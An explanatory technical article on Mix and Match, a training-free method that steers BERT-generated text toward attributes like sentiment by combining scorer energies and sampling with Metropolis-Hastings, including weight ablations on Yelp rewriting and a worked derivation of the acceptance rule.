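# Controlling Language Models with External Scorers and No Training: Mix and Match Sampling and Its Limits

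## What does it mean to control a language model without training it?

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model write text with a particular property, called an attribute, such as a positive sentiment, a given topic, a formal tone or a lack of insults. Common methods train either the language model itself or a second model that steers it. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) proposed a method that avoids this training. It takes existing models that can each score a whole text for one property, such as fluency or sentiment, adds up their scores, and samples sentences with good totals. Any model or rule that can score a text in this way is called a scorer, or "expert".

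In one Mix and Match test task, the sentence has to begin with "the movie" and express a given sentiment. When the target was positive, one result was "the movie was family-friendly and a success in japan". When the target was negative, the method produced "the movie received only two nominations and earned no grand prix". The second sentence has hardly any negative words. "Nominations" and "grand prix" would suit a rave review, but "only" and "no" turn them into a disappointment. Much of the difficulty of control comes from the fact that sentiment depends on the whole sentence.

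### Language models and classifiers

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-2 or the models behind today's chatbots, writes from left to right. At each step it gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text $X$ of $n$ tokens is the product of the steps:

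$$P(X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})$$

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked language model. It learns to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides, which makes it good at filling a gap in the middle of a sentence. But it has no built-in order for writing a sentence, and no simple product like the one above gives the sentence's probability.

A classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each label, but it doesn't write text itself. A sentiment classifier, for example, might return 0.97 for "positive" on the sentence about Japan. Public repositories such as Hugging Face hold many ready-made classifiers, most of which are designed for finished texts.

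### Why whole-text attributes are hard to enforce token by token

An autoregressive model fixes each token before the rest of the text exists. This does no harm for some constraints. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) calls rules like poetic metre "prefix-checkable", since a program can guarantee the metre by never choosing a word that breaks it. Topic, formality and sentiment can't be guaranteed this way. For example, a sentence that begins "The movie received" can still become praise or complaint.

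Bayes' rule shows what the model would need. To write text with attribute $a$, one multiplies the ordinary probability of each candidate token by the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given everything up to and including that token. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, write this second factor out as a sum over every possible continuation:

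$$P(a\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_{x_{>t}}P(a\mid x_{\le t},x_{>t})\;P(x_{>t}\mid x_{\le t})$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is the text so far and $x_{>t}$ is what might follow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens still to write, the sum has about $10^{47}$ terms. That is too many to enumerate, so methods that steer token by token approximate the sum. Some train a model to estimate it from the unfinished text, while others sample a few continuations and average over them. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) also starts from the need to "look ahead" at every step.

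A much simpler option is to generate many complete texts and keep the ones that a classifier passes. Yang and Klein point out that this method, called rejection sampling, is correct in principle but can be very inefficient. It may be adequate for producing a positive sentence about a movie, since a fair share of ordinary continuations are positive. It becomes inefficient when the attribute is rare or several attributes have to hold at once. If one text in ten thousand qualifies, each success takes about ten thousand attempts on average.

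### The available approaches

Prompting means asking for the attribute in words. It needs no training by the user, but it needs a model that follows instructions. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz re-tested twelve systems, including two prompted models, under common conditions. Llama 2 70B, given a plain instruction and no examples, produced the requested sentiment in about 91% of its outputs and the requested topic (one of four) in about 56%. That model dates from 2023, and current ones should do better.

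Fine-tuning continues training the language model on texts that have the attribute. Each new attribute may need its own training run and data. Yang and Klein add that the fine-tuning texts also differ from the model's usual output in other ways, which the model learns along with the attribute.

A third approach leaves the language model unchanged and trains an auxiliary model to adjust the language model's choice of each token. PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts take this approach, though they differ in what they train and where they intervene.

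Mix and Match uses existing models to score whole texts. It starts from "the movie" followed by a row of blanks, which BERT fills and refills one at a time. The scorers rate the full-length draft after each proposed change, so they don't have to predict how an unfinished sentence will end. Weng and colleagues group the method with MuCoLa and COLD, which also sample entire sequences, and note that this kind of sampling requires a lot of computation. The words in the output come from BERT, so the original experiments control a small masked language model and don't use a GPT-style model to generate text.

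### What "learning-free" covers

Controlling a language model without training means that, once the scorers are available, combining them doesn't involve updating any model's parameters. This requires neither fine-tuning the language model nor training a controller.

Most of the scorers, however, are trained models. BERT learned to predict tokens by training on books and Wikipedia, and the sentiment scorer learned from labelled Yelp reviews. BertScore, which measures similarity in meaning for rewriting tasks, runs on another pretrained model. Only a few scorers are plain rules. One counts how many tokens differ from the original sentence, another counts words from a topic list, and a third counts verbs from a lexicon of "agency", which separates characters who "pursue" from characters who "wish".

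Mireshghallah and colleagues also did some training. They fine-tuned BERT-based attribute classifiers on the training portions of their test datasets, which took less than two GPU-hours. They write that any ready-made classifier could have worked, and that they trained their own for a controlled comparison. They reserved ready-made classifiers from Hugging Face for evaluation, so that the classifier that guided a sentence was not the only one used to evaluate it. Their claim that a ready-made classifier could have guided the sampling is easy to believe for Yelp sentiment, because the one they used for evaluation was itself a ready-made classifier for Yelp reviews. The claim is less obvious for an attribute where the nearest public classifier was trained on a different kind of text, and their main experiments don't cover that case.

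Someone also has to choose how much each scorer counts, and Mix and Match sets these weights by hand. The sentiment scorer had a weight of 40 against 1 for fluency in the prompted sentiment task, and a weight of 100 in sentence rewriting. The paper describes the choice as simple because the trade-offs are clear: more weight on the classifier strengthens the attribute, and more weight on similarity preserves more of the original sentence. Choosing weights still requires generating text, checking the results and trying again. Sampling and weight-tuning for the whole paper occupied four GPUs for ten to fourteen days, or roughly 1,000 to 1,300 GPU-hours. Most of that was presumably for the experiments rather than the search for weights, but it gives an idea of where a learning-free method uses its computation.

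Control without training still depends on labelled data that the classifier's builders collected earlier. If no classifier exists for an attribute, the user must write a rule or train a classifier. This is easier than training a step-by-step controller like FUDGE's, since an ordinary classifier of finished texts is enough.

### Where the method came from

The idea of multiplying models together is older than the models that Mix and Match uses. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed combining several probabilistic models of the same data by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. In a language model, for example, one expert could check that the tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. A sentence that fails either test gets a low product, however well it does on the other. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing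 Contrastive Divergence*, noted that an expert's output need not be a probability, so long as it is positive. Mix and Match relies on this because a sentiment classifier gives probabilities over labels, not over sentences.

Hinton wanted to train the experts together so that each would cover for the others' mistakes, whereas Mix and Match combines separately trained models. It is closer to the logarithmic opinion pool, which Hinton mentions in passing. That method takes a weighted average of the log-probabilities of separately trained models. Mix and Match also uses products of experts to generate text, which Hinton saw as their weak point because samples from a product are hard to draw. He recommended them for perception, where a system doesn't need to generate anything.

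A way to draw sentences from BERT made this feasible for text. Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, started from a row of blanks, then repeatedly picked a position at random and had BERT predict the token there. They compared the results with those of the first GPT, a left-to-right model of about the same size as the smaller BERT. Human raters scored the sentences for fluency out of 4, giving GPT 2.80, the smaller BERT 2.65 and the larger BERT 2.37. BERT's sentences were far more varied. On a measure of how much the samples resemble one another, BERT scored about 10 and GPT 40. Salazar, Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, used BERT to score existing sentences. They hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden tokens.

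Wang and Cho wrongly argued that BERT defines a proper probability distribution over sentences and that their procedure samples from it. Cho published a correction in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak* after colleagues at New York University spotted the error. The proof treated the score at each position as if it did not depend on the tokens at other positions, but BERT takes all the tokens as input.

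BERT's gap-filling predictions may therefore contradict each other. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks Behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) gives an example with two-token texts and a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b. Suppose a model fills the left gap with a copy of the right token 99% of the time, but fills the right gap by a fair coin flip, whatever the left token is. The coin flip implies that the two tokens are independent, while the copying implies that they nearly always match. No distribution over pairs fits both, so a sampler that uses these predictions as they are has no well-defined target.

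Goyal and colleagues fixed this by defining the target separately. They assigned every sentence an energy, a single number that is lower for more probable sentences, and computed it from BERT's own scores. BERT's predictions served only as suggestions, which the sampler accepted or rejected according to the energy. This is the Metropolis-Hastings method, a standard tool from statistics. A year later, two of the three authors wrote *Mix and Match* with Mireshghallah. The new paper kept the sampler but let a sentiment classifier or a word list contribute to the energy alongside BERT.

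### Why one might want this

Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in slides on *Mix and Match*, motivate the method by noting that many trained classifiers and hand-made rules already exist, and that rival methods cannot use them as they are. PPLM's classifiers read the internal states of one particular language model, so they must be retrained if the language model changes. FUDGE needs a predictor that works on unfinished text. A Mix and Match scorer takes plain text and returns a number. It can have any architecture, and the method doesn't need its gradients. The user also doesn't need a collection of texts with the desired attribute, which the 2022 paper describes as an advantage for both privacy and convenience.

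The term "black box" fits the attribute scorers but not quite the whole system. The sampler needs BERT's probabilities for individual tokens, both to propose a change and to decide whether to accept it, so a chatbot service that returns only finished text could not replace BERT.

Swapping scorers also takes some work. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) describe adding energies as a general way to combine requirements without retraining, provided that the components are accurate, their scales are compatible, and the combination can be sampled from. If a new sentiment classifier's raw scores were ten times larger than the old one's, for example, they would dominate the fluency scores until someone reset the weights.

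The case for avoiding training also depends on how long training takes, and that has changed since 2022. Weng and colleagues' TRACE fits a simple statistical model to the language model once, and after that each new attribute needs only a very small classifier. They adapted it to 76 fictional characters in about three seconds each, and it added about 10% to the time per token. TRACE still requires training, and its classifiers are restricted to one weight per token in the vocabulary. It also needs a whole-text scorer to supply the ratings used to train each classifier. But where three seconds of training is enough, avoiding training is a weak reason to accept slow generation. Mix and Match makes most sense when a scorer is too complex to reduce to token weights, or when someone wants to try a combination of scorers right away and change it soon after.

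## How do separate scorers become one target distribution?

Mix and Match starts from scores that have little in common: a sum of numbers from BERT, a classifier's output, and a count of changed tokens. To sample sentences, it needs a single probability for every possible text, which it gets by turning each score into a positive factor and multiplying the factors.

### Multiplying probabilities and adding energies

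Imagine that only three texts exist, and that a fluency model and a sentiment classifier give them these probabilities:

| Text | Fluency model | Classifier, "positive" | Product | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent praise | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.93 |
| Fluent complaint | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.0245 | 0.05 |
| Garbled happy words | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.509, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. Averaging the two models would work much worse. Even with the classifier's column rescaled to sum to one, the garbled text would end up with about a quarter of the probability, because its high sentiment score would make up for its low fluency. Hinton noted that, in general, an average of several models can't be sharper than the models in it, while a product can.

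Energies are another way of writing the same product. If a text's energy is minus the logarithm of its probability, $E_i(X)=-\log p_i(X)$, then

$$p_1(X)\,p_2(X)=e^{-E_1(X)}\,e^{-E_2(X)}=e^{-(E_1(X)+E_2(X))}$$

so multiplying probabilities means adding energies. Nothing on the right-hand side requires $E_1$ or $E_2$ to come from a probability. The factor $e^{-E}$ is positive for any number $E$, and a product of experts needs only positive factors. A count of changed tokens can therefore serve as an energy too. With $k$ scorers and a weight $\alpha_i$ for each, the target distribution is

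$$p(X)=\frac{e^{-E(X)}}{Z},\qquad E(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i E_i(X),\qquad Z=\sum_{X'}e^{-E(X')}$$

Here $Z$ is the normalising constant, which was 0.509 in the example. It sums over every text the method could produce.

The sum for $Z$ is far too long to compute. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) multiplied a language model by a learned energy, with a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and generated passages of 40 tokens. The sum for a single prompt would have had about $10^{188}$ terms. An autoregressive model avoids the problem because its probabilities sum to one at every step, which makes $Z$ equal to 1.

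If text can be any length, no algorithm can compute the normalizing constant $Z$ in every case. Lin and McCarthy (2022) show this in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models* with an example built from an arbitrary computer program. Every string of zeros and ones gets a small weight that depends on its length, and these weights sum to 1. A string that records a complete, halting run of the program gets an extra weight $k$. It is easy to check whether a given string is such a record. But $Z$ is $1+k$ if the program halts and 1 if it runs forever, so a general method for computing $Z$ would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Mix and Match fixes the length of the text in advance, so its $Z$ exists and can be computed in principle.

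It also never needs the constant. $Z$ is the same for all texts and cancels when one compares two of them:

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}=e^{E(B)-E(A)}$$

The sampler's rule for accepting or rejecting a change uses only ratios of this kind. The cancellation also means that adding the same amount to every text's energy changes nothing, so a scorer influences the result only through the differences between the scores it gives to different texts.

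### The scorers

The fluency scorer is BERT, with the energy that Goyal and colleagues had proposed. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$E_{\text{mlm}}(X)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t, X_{\setminus t})$$

where $X_{\setminus t}$ is the text with token $t$ hidden. The function $f$ is BERT's logit for the true token, meaning the raw number that BERT computes before a final step converts such numbers into probabilities. As in the scoring method of Salazar and colleagues, the software hides each token in turn, so scoring one text takes one run of BERT per token.

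Goyal and colleagues also tried summing log-probabilities instead of logits. Mireshghallah and colleagues report energies of about −160 for generated sentences of 12 tokens, −271 for 20 and −692 for 50. These must be negated sums of logits, at 13 or 14 per token, because a negated log-probability can't be negative. With this energy, adding an ordinary token to a sentence makes the sentence more probable. That would be a serious flaw if the method could choose the sentence's length, but it does no harm when the length is fixed.

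There is no proof that low energy means good English, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's training doesn't minimise this energy. Their evidence comes from experiments in which translations with lower energy overlapped more with human translations, and freely generated sentences with lower energy scored as more fluent.

For the attribute classifier, Mireshghallah and colleagues give the formula

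$$E_{\text{disc}}(X)=-\log p(a\mid X)$$

where $a$ is the target attribute. The sentence just before the formula, however, describes the term as the classifier's raw logits for that attribute. These are different quantities, and the difference grows with the weight. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, repeats both descriptions without choosing between them.

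Two scorers compare a rewritten text $X$ with its source $X'$. The Hamming distance, $E_{\text{hamm}}(X,X')$, is the number of positions at which the tokens differ. For example, the method rewrote a restaurant review in the paper by changing "ok" to "wonderful" for the food and "worst" to "finest" for the service, which gives a distance of 2. BERTScore, $E_{\text{fuzzy}}(X,X')$, represents each token as a vector, matches it with its closest counterpart in the other text, and averages the similarities. Replacing a token with a synonym lowers BERTScore only slightly but adds 1 to the Hamming distance.

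BERTScore goes up as texts become more alike, whereas an energy should go down. Read literally, the paper's formula adds BERTScore with a positive weight, which would reward the sampler for changing the meaning. The intended sign is clear from a follow-up with two of the same authors, *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023), which explicitly uses negative BERTScore.

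The word counts for topic and agency need a minus sign too, so that more matches give lower energy. The topic list came from FUDGE.

Generating a sentence from a prompt needs only fluency and the attribute:

$$E_{\text{gen}}(X)=E_{\text{mlm}}(X)+\alpha E_{\text{disc}}(X)$$

Rewriting an existing sentence adds the two comparisons with the source:

$$E_{\text{rev}}(X)=E_{\text{gen}}(X)+\gamma E_{\text{fuzzy}}(X,X')+\beta E_{\text{hamm}}(X,X')$$

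Individual tasks leave terms out or add a word count. For sentiment rewriting, Mireshghallah and colleagues dropped BERTScore on the grounds that changing a few words is usually enough. For formality they kept it, since a formal sentence and its informal equivalent may share few tokens. Fluency always had a weight of 1, and the other weights were as follows:

| Task | Classifier | Hamming | BERTScore | Verb count |
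|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted sentiment | 40 | – | – | – |
| Sentiment rewriting | 100 | 25 or 50 | – | – |
| Formality rewriting | 140 | 15 or 50 | 100 or 300 | – |
| Agency rewriting | 100 | 50 | – | 100 |

In formality rewriting, the setting with the lower Hamming weight also had the lower BERTScore weight. Some versions of the agency task used only the classifier, and others used only the verb count.

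### What a weight of 100 means

The weights have a simple interpretation in one special case. Suppose that the fluency term is minus the log-probability of a true language model, as in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023), which builds the same kind of energy on an autoregressive model. Suppose also that the classifier term is $-\log p(a\mid X)$ with a weight of 1. Then

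$$p(X)\propto p_{\text{LM}}(X)\,p(a\mid X)$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of the language model's texts, given that they have the attribute. The language model is the prior, and the classifier gives the likelihood. Rejection sampling would give the same distribution if it kept each text with probability $p(a\mid X)$.

The algebra still works with BERT, but the prior is then whatever distribution the sum of logits defines, and BERT was not trained to make that distribution match real text.

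A weight of $\alpha$ raises the classifier's probability to that power:

$$p(X)\propto p_{\text{LM}}(X)\,p(a\mid X)^{\alpha}$$

A weight of 100 has the same effect as 100 independent readers each calling the text positive. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the same target as the prior times $e^{r(X)/\beta}$, where $r$ is a reward and $\beta$ is a temperature, unrelated to the Hamming weight above. A common form of reward training also targets this distribution. If the reward is $\log p(a\mid X)$, the temperature is $1/\alpha$, so weights of 40 to 140 correspond to temperatures between 0.025 and about 0.007. As the temperature approaches zero, the language model stops mattering and all the probability moves to the texts with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it would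 be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because it would leave a model that can write only one sentence.

By contrast, when Hinton considered building a product of separately trained experts, he raised each one to a fractional power, which amounts to a weight below 1.

An example shows how much the weight can change. Suppose that text A is 3 nats more fluent than text B. A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so 3 nats means that the language model considers A about 20 times as probable. The classifier gives A a 0.90 probability of being positive and B a 0.99 probability. Then

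$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}=3-\alpha\log\frac{0.99}{0.90}\approx 3-0.095\,\alpha$$

Under the target distribution, A is about 18 times as likely as B at a weight of 1. The two texts are equally likely at a weight of about 31. B is roughly twice as likely as A at 40, the weight for prompted sentiment, and about 690 times as likely at 100. A reader would probably call both texts positive and prefer the more fluent one. A high weight can therefore make a less fluent text more likely because of a difference in classifier confidence that readers may not notice.

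How strongly the classifier term favours extreme text depends on which description of the term is right. If it is minus the log-probability, then at a weight of 100, raising the probability of the desired label from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the energy by 9.5 nats. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the energy by only 0.9 more, so the classifier has little further influence once it is confident. If the term uses raw logits, in a two-label classifier with equal and opposite logits, each of those steps would lower the energy by almost 120 nats, and the target would keep favouring ever more extreme text. Forristal and colleagues write the term as minus the log-probability, which is safer because its effect levels off.

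The scorers' different scales help explain why the weights are so large. BERT energies can differ by tens of nats between two sets of readable sentences. At 20 tokens, Mix and Match outputs scored about −271 and PPLM outputs about −237. When a classifier's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99, its log-probability rises by only 4.6, so a classifier with a weight of 1 would often have no visible effect.

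BERTScore varies even less. The outputs of entire systems in the formality task scored between 0.89 and 0.93, so a weight of 100 turns a typical difference of 0.01 into one nat. In that task, tripling the weight from 100 to 300 reduced the average number of changed tokens only from 5.2 to 4.9. Hamming distance rises by one with every changed token, so a weight of 50 gives each change a penalty of 50 nats.

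Word counts can have just as strong an effect. In the agency task, each additional verb from the desired list lowers the energy by 100, while each additional changed token raises it by 50. Ignoring the classifier, turning another word into an agency verb therefore lowers the total energy unless it worsens the fluency score by more than 50 nats. The count has no upper limit, so a sentence that already has one suitable verb is still rewarded for a second.

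The overall size of the weights matters as well as their proportions. Doubling every weight, including the one on fluency, leaves the ranking of texts unchanged but squares every probability ratio. A text that was 10 times as probable as another becomes 100 times as probable, so the samples become less varied.

### Balancing the weights on Yelp reviews

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested how each term affects sentiment rewriting. The task was to reverse the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, while keeping the rest of the content. The table below shows their ablation, in which they switched terms off or changed their weights. The last row is a setting from their main results. The internal classifier is part of the energy, while the external classifier is used only to evaluate the results. Perplexity comes from GPT-2 XL. BLEU measures word overlap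 with human rewrites, and higher is better.

| Classifier weight | Fluency weight | Hamming weight | Internal accuracy | External accuracy | Perplexity | Tokens changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 84.5% | 3,825 | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 81.7% | 67.4% | 1,612 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 24.7% | 29.3% | 101 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 4.3% | 5.0% | 110 | 0.002 | 23.6 |
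| 100 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 143 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 94.7% | 82.8% | 191.5 | 1.8 | 19.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 97.5% | 90.0% | 163.5 | 2.8 | 15.8 |

With the classifier as the only scorer, the method reached 99.0% internal accuracy, but its output was close to gibberish, with a perplexity of 3,825 compared with 169.5 for the human rewrites. Although BERT still proposed every new token, the acceptance rule corrects for BERT's proposal probabilities, so fluency affects the target distribution only if the energy includes a term for it.

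Adding a Hamming term with a weight of 1 did little to preserve the source. Each changed token made a text only 2.7 times less probable, while BERT's vocabulary offers about 30,000 tokens for each position, so the many altered texts together outweighed the few faithful ones. With a weight of 50, each change makes a text about $5\times10^{21}$ times less probable, which is more than enough to offset the number of alternatives. At that weight, with no classifier term favoring changes, the sampler changed almost nothing.

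The setting that returned nearly every sentence unchanged has the highest BLEU in the table. The human rewrites share many words with the originals, so copying the original scores well. Someone who tuned the weights for BLEU alone would choose this setting, even though it is useless.

Classifier and fluency together gave the best external accuracy, 96.5%, and a perplexity of 143, below that of the human rewrites. But the sampler replaced about seven tokens per sentence, and the BLEU of 2.9 suggests that little of the original content remained. Adding the Hamming term reduced the changes to 1.8 tokens per sentence, but external accuracy fell to 82.8% and perplexity rose to 191.5. Compared with the classifier alone, the full energy lowered internal accuracy by 4.3 points but produced text that was far more fluent and much closer to the source.

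The last two rows differ only in the Hamming weight. Halving it from 50 to 25 raised external accuracy by about seven points and improved perplexity, but it also changed one more token per sentence and lowered BLEU by about four points. The better setting depends on how much of the original the user wants to keep. The trade-offs are as clear as the paper claims, but a user can't work out from them in advance that 50 is a sensible value and 1 is not. Finding that out also requires a measure of success that a copied sentence can't satisfy.

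Forristal and colleagues tried to tune the weights more systematically. Their energy had only two terms, a style classifier and BERTScore, and they adjusted the weights by hand until both terms had the same average size on their Shakespeare test set. The resulting weights, 20 for the classifier and 120 for BERTScore, worked for three of their four rewriting directions. They had to double the classifier's weight for turning informal text into formal text because too few sentences changed style. One likely reason is that terms with the same average size can differ in influence. A term that is large but nearly the same for every text has almost no influence, so the spread of each term matters more than its average. Choosing the weights on the test set may also have made their results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

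Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, report that methods with weighted energies often balance fluency and control poorly even after extensive tuning. They attribute this more to the sampling than to the weights. The methods they analysed adjust a text as continuous numbers and convert it back into tokens, which changes the text only in small steps. Mix and Match works directly on tokens, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, but its outputs still depend on the sampler as well as the energy. Each row of the Yelp table comes from chains that passed over the sentence only about eight times, which may be too few to reach the target distribution that the weights define.

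## How does the sampler produce a sentence?

The target distribution assigns a probability to every text, but we can't sample from it directly. Mix and Match instead starts from a draft and revises it one token at a time. BERT proposes each revision, and a rule based on the combined energy determines whether it is kept. The successive drafts form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each item depends only on the one before it. With the right rule, each text appears in a long enough chain as often as the target distribution requires.

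### The steps

For a prompted sentence, the sampler takes a prompt such as "the movie" and adds a fixed number of masks, the special tokens that mark a gap for BERT. The prompt tokens stay frozen. For a rewrite, the sampler starts from the source sentence and may change any token, but the number of tokens stays the same. It then works as follows:

1. Pick a position that isn't frozen.
2. Put a mask there and run BERT, which returns a probability for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary.
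3. Draw a replacement at random according to those probabilities. Record BERT's probability for the new token and for the old one.
4. Insert the new token and compute the combined energy of the resulting text, using every scorer.
5. Calculate the acceptance probability from the two energies and the two BERT probabilities.
6. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no larger than the acceptance probability, keep the new text. Otherwise, put the old token back.
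7. Move to another position. Once every free position has had a turn, in random order, one sweep is complete and the next begins.

The sampler outputs the draft left after the last sweep. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran 15 sweeps for prompted sentiment, 8 for rewriting sentiment or agency, and 5 for rewriting formality. They ran a separate chain for every sentence. In a variant of the agency task where only one given verb could change, the sampler made 30 proposals for that verb.

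A text that still contains masks has no meaningful energy, so when Goyal and colleagues generated text from blanks, they accepted every proposal until no masks remained and then began applying the acceptance rule. Mix and Match follows their scheme, so the first full draft of a prompted sentence presumably comes from BERT alone, with no influence from the classifier.

Two other ways of choosing the replacement are simpler to describe but much less practical. The sampler could pick any word from the vocabulary with equal probability, but almost every such word would ruin the sentence. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* puts the acceptance rate of naive random changes to text at close to zero. The sampler could also compute the energy for all 30,000 possible tokens at the chosen position and draw from the exact distribution. This method, called Gibbs sampling,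 needs no acceptance test, but every scorer would have to process 30,000 texts for a single step. BERT's proposals are a compromise, because they are usually plausible and take only one run of the model to produce.

### The acceptance probability

Let $X$ be the current text and $\bar X$ the proposed one, which differs from it only at position $i$. The old token is $x_i$ and the new one is $\bar x_i$. The probability of accepting the change is

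$$a(X\to\bar X)=\min\left(1,\;\frac{e^{-E(\bar X)}\;p_{\text{mlm}}(x_i\mid X_{\setminus i})}{e^{-E(X)}\;p_{\text{mlm}}(\bar x_i\mid X_{\setminus i})}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{mlm}}$ is BERT's probability for a token at the masked position, given the rest of the text. The energies favour changes that improve the total score. The BERT probabilities correct for the fact that BERT proposes some words more often than others. If BERT proposes "good" ten times as often as "superb", then "good" gets ten times as many chances to enter the text. Dividing by the new token's probability cancels this advantage.

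Suppose that the current draft is "the food was terrible", the target is positive sentiment, and BERT proposes "wonderful" for the last word. The relevant numbers are as follows:

| | "terrible" (old) | "wonderful" (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency energy | $E_0$ | $E_0+1$ |
| Classifier's probability of "positive" | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| BERT's probability for the word | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With $-\log p(a\mid X)$ as the classifier's energy and a weight of $\alpha$, the fraction in the acceptance formula is

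$$e^{-1}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.02}\right)^{\alpha}\times\frac{0.10}{0.05}$$

At a weight of 1, this equals $0.368\times47.5\times2$, or about 35. That is more than 1, so the sampler always accepts the change, even though BERT scores the new sentence as slightly less fluent. The reverse change inverts the fraction, so if the text already has "wonderful" and BERT proposes "terrible", the sampler accepts about 3% of the time.

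### Why the rule leads to the target distribution

These numbers illustrate how the rule keeps the two sentences in the right proportion. If we ignore BERT's proposal probabilities, the target distribution at weight 1 makes the "wonderful" sentence $0.368\times47.5\approx17.5$ times as probable as the "terrible" one. We can picture many chains already in this proportion, with 100 at "terrible" and 1,747 at "wonderful", all now revising the last word.

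Of the 100 chains at "terrible", BERT proposes "wonderful" in 5, and all 5 switch. Of the 1,747 at "wonderful", BERT proposes "terrible" in about 175, and the rule accepts about 3% of those proposals, so 5 switch to "terrible". Because the same number of chains switch each way, the proportion doesn't change.

The name for this property is detailed balance. To see that it holds in general, write $\pi(X)$ for the target probability and $q(\bar X\mid X)$ for the probability of proposing $\bar X$ from $X$. The traffic from $X$ to $\bar X$ is

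$$\pi(X)\,q(\bar X\mid X)\,a(X\to\bar X)=\min\big(\pi(X)\,q(\bar X\mid X),\;\pi(\bar X)\,q(X\mid\bar X)\big)$$

The right-hand side stays the same when $X$ and $\bar X$ are swapped, so chains move between the two texts at the same rate in both directions. If this is true for every pair of texts, a population of chains that matches the target distribution still matches it after each step.

The rule uses the target only through the ratio $\pi(\bar X)/\pi(X)$, so the normalising constant $Z$ cancels. The same cancellation makes the rule useful with newer models. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses the rule to sample from a sharpened version of a language model's own distribution, which makes likely texts even more likely. Its proposals rewrite everything after a random point in the text, but the acceptance formula has the same form.

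Mireshghallah and colleagues print a slightly different formula, with BERT's probability for the new token in both the numerator and the denominator, where the two would cancel. This is probably a misprint. They write in the next sentence that a proposal is more acceptable if BERT is less likely to propose it, which is true only of the correct formula, and the algorithm they adopted from Goyal and colleagues has the old token's probability in the numerator.

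Implementing the printed formula would produce a different sampler. In the example, it would accept the reverse change about 6% of the time rather than 3%. Twice as many chains would leave "wonderful" as arrived, until "wonderful" was only about 8.7 times as common as "terrible". At a single position, the printed formula effectively multiplies the target by BERT's probability for the token, which counts BERT's preference a second time. With many positions, the resulting distribution may have no simple description, because BERT's predictions at different positions can conflict.

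### Why BERT's predictions are not enough

If BERT's predictions were the exact conditional probabilities of the target distribution, the fraction in the acceptance formula would always equal 1. The sampler could then accept every proposal, as Wang and Cho did when they generated text from BERT. Accepting every proposal can't work for controlled sentences, because BERT's predictions don't account for the classifier. It is also doubtful for uncontrolled text, because BERT's predictions can be inconsistent with each other.

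In the two-token example from Goyal and colleagues, the left token copies the right one 99% of the time, while the right token is a coin flip between a and b. If a sampler repeatedly redraws the tokens from these predictions, the share of matching pairs depends on the order of the redrawing:

| Order in which the sampler fills the gaps | Pairs that match in the long run |
|---|---|
| Left, then right | 50% |
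| Right, then left | 99% |
| Either one at random each time | 74.5% |

The coin flip destroys any match that the copying produced if the right token comes last, but the match remains if the left token comes last. The same model therefore gives three distributions, and nothing in its predictions identifies one of them as correct.

With an energy and an acceptance rule, the order in which the sampler visits positions no longer matters, because each update preserves the target distribution by itself. If the energy is minus the sum of the two log-probabilities, matching pairs have 99% of the target probability. When the text is "aa" and the sampler redraws the right token, the model proposes b half the time, but the rule accepts only about 1% of those proposals. When it redraws the left token, the model proposes b just 1% of the time, and the rule accepts it every time.

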